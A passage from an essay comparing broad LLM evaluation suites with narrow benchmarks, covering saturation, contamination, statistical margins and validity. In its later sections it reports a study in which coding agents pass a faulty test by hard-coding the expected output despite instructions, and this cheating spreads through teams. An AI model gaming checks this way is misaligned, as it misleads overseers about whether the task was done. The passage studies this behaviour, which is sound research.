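The score may therefore be close to 25% only by coincidence. If GPT-4 refused half the questions and got 51% of the others right, it would score 25.5% without guessing. With solved examples, which show that an answer is expected anyway, its chain-of-thought score recovered to 62.6%.

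Further tests could separate the three explanations:

| Check | If memory is the cause | If the options give answers away | If the model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the saved outputs | The model recalls details of the missing text | It reasons from the wording of the options | It writes that it can't answer |
| Use an exam written after training | The score falls towards 25% | The score stays high | Refusals continue |
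| Give people the same questions without passages | People score about 25% | People score well above 25% | No effect |
| Require a letter every time | Little change | Little change | The score rises |

The first check would take little work because Zhong and colleagues published the models' outputs. Until someone runs the other checks, it is hard to treat GPT-4's 88.8% on the full test as a measure of reading. When GPT-4 was given solved examples, adding the passages raised its score by only 25 points.

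### How quickly models outgrew the suites

Saturation is the point at which the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Parts of HELM were close to it from the start, with a best score of about 95.5% on film reviews in 2022. The other suites lasted longer:

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | GPT-4, 59.2% (April 2023) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 84.4% (September 2026) |
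| BIG-Bench Hard | text-davinci-003, 72% (2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.1% (October 2024) |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | o3-mini, 44.8% (February 2025) | Gemma 4 31B, 74.4% (May 2026) |

The figure for Claude comes from Codesota's *BIG-Bench Hard*, which collects published scores. Researchers picked BIG-Bench Hard's tasks in 2022 because models did poorly on them, but two years later the best score was close to the maximum. The questions come from BIG-bench, so contamination could explain some of the rise in scores, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because models also improved quickly on newer tests.

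AGIEval still has some room at the top, though its two scores may come from different versions of the test.

Models are also outgrowing tests faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months.

### HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities

In December 2023, a year after releasing the original suite, Liang and colleagues replaced it with the much smaller HELM Lite. It kept question answering, mathematics and a sample of MMLU, and added medical exam questions, legal tasks and translation into English from five languages. It dropped the passage-ranking test because of the cost and used one set of solved examples instead of three.

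HELM Lite also gave up measuring seven qualities on the same tests and kept only capabilities. It dropped calibration because evaluators could not get probabilities from many newer models. Liang and colleagues moved safety to a separate project with MLCommons, an industry group.

They dropped robustness and fairness because both had been closely correlated with accuracy. This is a weak argument, because HELM's formulas partly produced that correlation. A high correlation can also hide important exceptions, such as the 2022 model that lost nearly half its score on questions about stories when the text contained typos.

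HELM Lite also penalized answers in the wrong format. GPT-4 ranked first, but the newer GPT-4 Turbo did worse because it followed the required format less well. Liang and colleagues defend the penalty by arguing that a program reading the output needs the right format, though a person would not mind. No model led on every test. The 34-billion-parameter Yi, for example, was the best at answering questions about stories.

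The 2023 announcement listed open-ended instructions and conversation as gaps. HELM Capabilities, which followed in 2025, partly filled them. It has five tests, chosen because the best models still had room to improve on them:

- **MMLU-Pro** tests academic knowledge, with up to ten options per question instead of four.
- **GPQA** tests graduate-level science.
- **Omni-MATH** has problems from mathematical olympiads.
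- **IFEval** gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.
- **WildBench** uses requests that people had sent to chatbots, and language models grade the replies.

HELM Capabilities includes none of the 16 core scenarios from 2022, although its MMLU-Pro test is based on MMLU. Developers therefore can't measure progress since 2022 by comparing the two leaderboards unless they run old models on the new tests.

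### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Mehran Kazemi and colleagues at Google took a different approach in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. They kept the 23 skills in BIG-Bench Hard and wrote or found a harder task for each, so that the new suite would be as varied as the old one. These are some of the changes:

| Skill | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Decide whether an expression is true | Find the true expression among five, some of which contain factual claims |
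| Arithmetic | Calculate with ordinary operations | Calculate with newly defined operations |
| Word order | Recognise the normal order of English adjectives | Work out an invented order from examples |
| Sorting | Put words in alphabetical order | Sort by a changed alphabet, or find a mistake in worked steps |
| Brackets | Close a sequence of brackets | Find the first mistake in a worked solution |
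| Tables | Answer questions about a small table | Answer questions about a table with errors that the prompt describes |
| Humour | Spot a funny change to a name | Choose the funniest caption for a cartoon |

Several of these changes stop a model from relying on patterns it learned in training. Its training text contains English adjectives in their normal order millions of times, so only an invented order can test whether the model can infer a rule from examples. The new tasks also have longer prompts and need more steps.

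Kazemi and colleagues tested each draft task on two Google models and kept making it harder until both scored below 70%. This ensured that the test was difficult, but it also tailored the test to those two models' weaknesses. A model from another company might score higher on the same questions without being more capable overall.

In the first results, from February 2025, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. These scores are harmonic means, not the share of questions answered correctly. The reasoning model's advantage was largest on formal problems such as counting and logic, and smaller on humour, sarcasm and common sense.

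By May 2026, Google's Gemma 4 31B led LLM Stats' leaderboard for *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* with 74.4%. The leaderboard doesn't specify how it averages the tasks, so part of the rise in scores since 2025 may come from a more lenient formula. Small models still score very low on the test. *ReSyn* (2026) reports that a model of about 7 billion parameters did worse than a program that always gave each task's most common answer. Extra training on artificial reasoning problems raised the model's accuracy by about a quarter, to 14.3%. The test can therefore still measure progress in small models even when it no longer distinguishes between the largest ones.

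### Exams that changed after AGIEval copied them

AGIEval has changed less. Version 1.1 updated part of its Gaokao material, but its LSAT and SAT tasks still follow formats that those exams no longer use.

The LSAT dropped its analytical reasoning section, the logic puzzles, in August 2024, after a legal settlement with blind candidates who could not draw the diagrams that the puzzles call for. A second section of logical reasoning took its place. For GPT-4, the change would remove its weakest section and count one of its strongest twice:

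(80.6 + 80.6 + 85.1) / 3 = 82.1

Under the old format its average was 66.7. The model is the same in both cases, so the 15-point difference comes entirely from a decision about human candidates. The puzzles remain a useful test of reasoning, but an LSAT average that includes them no longer matches the exam law schools use. The SAT also changed in 2024, when the College Board replaced long reading passages with short ones, each followed by a single question.

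### HELM in maintenance mode

HELM's makers intended to keep updating the benchmark, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*. On June 1, 2026, the project entered maintenance mode. Volunteers now maintain the software as time allows, but they will not add new features or new leaderboard evaluations.

Stanford CRFM still accepts fixes to HELM's software and code for well-known models and tests, and anyone may copy the project and develop it independently. Two days after the change, the team announced the correction to HELM Arabic, so serious mistakes can still get fixed. But HELM sends its questions to models through companies' online services, and Stanford CRFM warns that tests may stop working when those services change or companies withdraw old models. Researchers may then be unable to repeat a published result, even with the original prompts.

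Keeping such a suite current is expensive, since testing one model can cost more than $10,000. Much of HELM's support came from companies with an interest in the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other developers let HELM Lite use their models for free. Stanford CRFM produced HELM Long Context with the luxury goods company LVMH, with funding from a Stanford programme for industry partners. It made HELM Arabic with Arabic.AI, whose model came first overall and on six of the seven tests. Partners can influence which leaderboards get built, but none of this shows that anyone altered a result, and HELM publishes every prompt and answer so that others can check.

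Private companies have taken over some of the work. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, replaced outdated tests in its index. One of the new tests compares documents and spreadsheets that models produce, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. Replacing tests keeps the index difficult but makes older scores hard to compare with new ones. A judge from one developer may also favour certain styles of work.

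Without a shared standard, readers have to rely more on developers' own figures, which often can't be compared. Stanford CRFM cites a Google announcement that compared Gemini Ultra's MMLU score with GPT-4's, although the two models had been prompted with different methods. The same problem led to HELM Long Context. Google had tested Gemini 2.0 on a private version of one benchmark, and Meta had not specified which version of another it used for Llama 4. HELM's old results remain available, but they can't be used to compare models that haven't been added.

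## What broad suites and narrow benchmarks each reveal

A tester who can ask 10,000 questions could ask 50 on each of 200 skills or 1,000 on each of ten. Testing 200 skills is more likely to reveal an unexpected weakness. With only ten, the tester gets a more precise score for each skill and can include questions hard enough to test the best models.

### A weakness nobody was looking for

Text-davinci-002 ranked first for accuracy in HELM's 2022 run but scored 40.8% on sorting papers for a systematic review (a study that gathers all the research on one question), where several weaker models scored 97.5%. The review was about ways to increase charitable donations, and the model had to judge whether a paper should pass the first screening from details such as its title and abstract. One published example is a computer graphics paper about faces, which is clearly irrelevant to the review.

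HELM was not designed to test this skill, which was only one of the 11 in RAFT. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) collected the kinds of jobs people already give to research assistants.

The result would have been hard to see in an average. If text-davinci-002 had scored 97.5% on this task too, its RAFT score would have risen from 66.7% to about 72%, and its equally weighted average across HELM's 16 core scenarios would have risen by only 0.3 points.

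The 97.5% is much less impressive than it looks, though. Alex and colleagues report that always giving the most common answer earns a macro-F1 of 0.493 on this task. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. If a program rejects every paper, its F1 is 0 for "included" and 2p / (1 + p) for "not included", where p is the share of papers that don't belong in the review. The average of the two gives:

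p / (1 + p) = 0.493, so p ≈ 0.97

About 97% of the papers are irrelevant, so a model could score about 97% accuracy by rejecting everything, without finding any relevant papers. Alex and colleagues chose F1 for RAFT because some of its tasks are this imbalanced, but HELM scored RAFT by accuracy.

The test was also tiny. Alex and colleagues keep the answers to their main test private, so Liang and colleagues used some of the 50 public examples for each task. The scores are consistent with a test of 40 papers, since 97.5% is 39 out of 40, and 40.8% is 49 out of 120, or 40 papers in each of HELM's three runs. If the models that scored 97.5% rejected every paper, only one of the 40 belonged in the review. In that case, nearly all of text-davinci-002's roughly 24 mistakes per run would have come from accepting irrelevant papers or from giving answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise.

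A researcher might still prefer a model that wastes reading time by accepting too many papers to a useless one that rejects them all. HELM's breadth revealed an oddity worth investigating. To find out which model screens papers best, somebody would have to test the models on several hundred papers, many of them relevant.

Anthropic's model was among HELM's three most accurate overall but scored 50.8% on RAFT, while the much smaller GPT-J scored at least 78%. Repeating the calculation above for all 11 RAFT tasks suggests that always giving the most common answer would score about 59%, so Anthropic's model probably did worse than that.

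HELM tested irregular word forms, which few people choosing a model would think to check. Text-davinci-002 and TNLG v2 were among the worst models on this test, although both were among the best on the core scenarios. Liang and colleagues suggest that the two models may have applied regular rules too widely, as a child might by writing "goed" for "went".

### How many questions a finding needs

The uncertainty in a score depends mainly on the number of questions:

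Margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

If a tester draws questions at random many times, the score will be within this margin of the model's true ability about 95% of the time. For scores near 50%, the margins are:

| Questions | Margin for one model's score | Margin for the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | ±20 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±4 points |

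The margin of error on the difference between two models' scores is usually smaller when both models answer the same questions, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many questions.

If a suite has 50 questions on each of 200 skills, each skill's score could be off by 14 points, but the average over all 10,000 questions has a margin of error of only one point. A broad suite can therefore rank models well overall while measuring their individual strengths and weaknesses imprecisely.

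Searching many scores for surprises adds a further risk. By chance alone, about ten of 200 scores will miss the model's true ability by more than the margin of error, and those are the scores most likely to attract attention. The remedy is to retest surprising results with new questions. Chance can't explain text-davinci-002's result, because even with 40 papers the margin of error around 40.8% is about 15 points.

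### How far a skill goes

GPT-4 scored 95.0% on AGIEval's SAT mathematics questions in 2023. Later models could improve on that score by at most five percentage points, so measuring their progress in mathematics required harder questions.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems in four tiers. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and describes the tier as saturated. The SAT questions could not have distinguished a model that scores 5% on Tier 4 from one that scores 98%.

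Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* shows how much luck can matter when a benchmark has few problems. Tier 4 originally had only 48, so a score of 5% means two or three solved. GPT-5 Pro solved six in each of two runs, scoring 13% both times, but only four were the same, so it solved eight different problems in total.

A small test also makes it hard to check for unfair advantages. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 private. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the two groups. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, the opposite of what cheating would produce. But Epoch AI found that this 30-point gap was not statistically significant. If the model had solved three more problems in the first group and three fewer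 in the second, the scores would have been 36% and 40%.

A narrow benchmark can also raise the standard for a good answer. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models can already write correct code, and ask whether the maintainer who decides which changes go into a project would accept it. They work for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark in which an agent works without help to fix one issue in a copy of a real open-source project. Hidden tests check the agent's change, and graders also assess it against criteria written by maintainers. The change must fix the issue without breaking anything else, build cleanly and follow the project's conventions.

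Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but it scored 49.1%, so its code often did not meet that standard.

### Leaks and faulty questions in SWE-bench Verified

Narrow benchmarks have many of the same faults as broad suites. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI published this version in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three people checking each one.

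By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of them, or 59.4%:

- **Tests that were too narrow** affected 49 problems. In one, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
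- **Tests that were too wide** affected 26. One set of tests covers three bugs, although the description mentions only one.
- **Other faults** affected seven.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, still more than the earlier estimate of 5% to 10% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solved all the problems except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

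Some models solved flawed problems, which was another warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter had been added in about version 4.1 of the software. Passing that test shows that the model had memorized details of the project's history, because skill alone would not have been enough.

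OpenAI looked for more leaks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini could recall the exact text pattern that the fix had changed.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and less serious leaks. FrontierMath avoids much of the risk of leaks by keeping its problems private, so Epoch AI can let models search the web while they work.

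### Breadth within one field

A suite can also be broad within a single field. *MedHELM* (2025) extends HELM to medicine. It bases its tasks on how clinicians think about their daily work, whereas the original HELM started from the topics of a research conference.

The list has three levels. A category is a broad area of medical activity, such as clinical decision support. A subcategory is a group of related tasks within it, such as supporting diagnostic decisions. A task is a single action in a patient's care, such as listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms (a differential diagnosis). Every MedHELM benchmark must correspond to a task.

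Some earlier medical suites sorted existing datasets into broad groups without consulting clinicians. Others put very different skills under the single label "generation". Writing a discharge summary and replying to a worried patient both involve generating text, but a hospital might trust a model with one and not the other. With MedHELM's list, the hospital can find the activity it has in mind and check that result instead of relying on an average.

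A benchmark's medical label doesn't guarantee that its scores predict how a model would perform on a ward. A written case may contain all the facts a model needs for a diagnosis, while a doctor with a real patient has to work out which facts to ask for. Specialists can make the tasks more realistic, but someone still has to compare the scores with results in practice.

### Whether any suite can measure general ability

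Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability people claim it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) gives intelligence as an example. A model that does well on a valid benchmark of intelligence is in some sense intelligent, but a high score on an invalid one may be irrelevant or even misleading.

*Measuring what Matters* reviews 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and offers a checklist for benchmark designers. It warns that weak links between tasks and abilities can lead to poorly supported scientific claims, misdirected research and badly grounded policy. RAFT is a small example, since anyone who took 97.5% as proof of skill at screening papers could have chosen a model that rejects every paper.

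The problem is greatest for tests of general ability. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticize AI researchers for treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones toward flexible, general AI. They argue that such benchmarks have serious limits as general measures of progress.

The formula for a score's margin of error assumes that the questions are a random sample from a known set, but nobody has a list of everything people might ask a model to do. A suite of 10,000 questions therefore gives a precise score only for the kinds of task its makers chose. Adding another hundred tasks changes what the average measures, but nobody can tell whether the new average is a better measure of general ability.

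Liang and colleagues accept that no suite can cover every use or quality, so they list what HELM leaves out. This reply is limited but reasonable, because a suite that doesn't measure generality can still compare models on the uses it covers and expose failures. Although no number of high scores could prove that a model can do everything, one clear failure at an ordinary task is enough to disprove it.

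The objection still applies to how people use the results. HELM ranked one model first, and a reader could easily conclude that it was the best choice for any purpose. The factor studies give some support for generalising, since a model's scores on some tests help predict its scores on others. But these are all benchmark scores, so the studies are weak evidence about how well a model would do work that no benchmark resembles.

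Results from narrow benchmarks support smaller claims, which are easier to check. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix bugs in 12 Python projects so that particular tests pass. People misread the score when they treat it as a measure of software engineering in general, which also involves deciding what to build and writing code that others can maintain.

### What a fixed set of questions misses

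Most benchmarks, broad or narrow, test one model at a time, but companies increasingly use AI agents in teams that build on one another's work. Vaid (2026) found that the same model can behave very differently in a team. That paper, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, is about models that pass a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly.

In these experiments, each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the answer needed to pass the faulty test.

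Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could open a shared file with their teammates' earlier code, which the system had marked as accepted or rejected. Among those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

The difference between 7% and 94% exaggerates the influence of teammates, because the team instructions also said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do it. A better comparison changed only the number of accepted cheats in the file. Cheating rose from 44% with no accepted cheats to 96% with one for the main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

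Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them went on to cheat anyway.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%.

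The evidence on whether the habit lasts is mixed. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. In a different experiment, agents started a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty file. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not.

These results don't apply to every model or kind of work. About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

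A fixed benchmark could capture part of this behaviour if its designers thought to include prompts that test for it. When Vaid put the files in a single prompt, two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. But a fixed benchmark could not reproduce the networks, where each agent's answer becomes part of what its neighbours see next, so researchers have to run the agents together to learn how far a cheat spreads.

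### Which test suits which decision

A broad suite is a good way to draw up a shortlist of models, especially if it includes costs. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that, on its broad Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task.

The buyer should then try the shortlisted models on examples of the actual work. With 200 examples, a gap of more than about ten points between two models is unlikely to be due to chance. The examples should include enough of the rare cases that matter, such as the relevant papers in a systematic review. The buyer should also count each kind of mistake separately.

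To track progress in one skill, researchers need a narrow benchmark with very hard questions, but it may not stay useful for long. FrontierMath's Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to nearly complete in 14 months. Researchers therefore need a harder test ready before the old one becomes too easy, and should run some models on both so that they can relate the scores. They should also audit the questions that strong models keep failing, since most of those on SWE-bench Verified turned out to be faulty. A broad suite can show whether other skills are improving at the same time.

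Judging a specific risk requires a test of that risk, because an average over 200 skills can hide the one that makes a model dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of whether the model could turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it uses in the public product. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and 100% on ExploitBench, where the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%.

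A perfect score shows that a model can do the tasks in a test, but not how much more it could do. The vulnerabilities in ExploitBench were also old enough that information about them could have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a new version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

A risk test should match the conditions in which the model will work. A company that tested gpt-5.6-luna alone on Vaid's problems would have expected about one agent in 14 to cheat. If the company then put the model in a team with a shared record, a single accepted cheat could have led nearly all the agents that saw it to cheat too.
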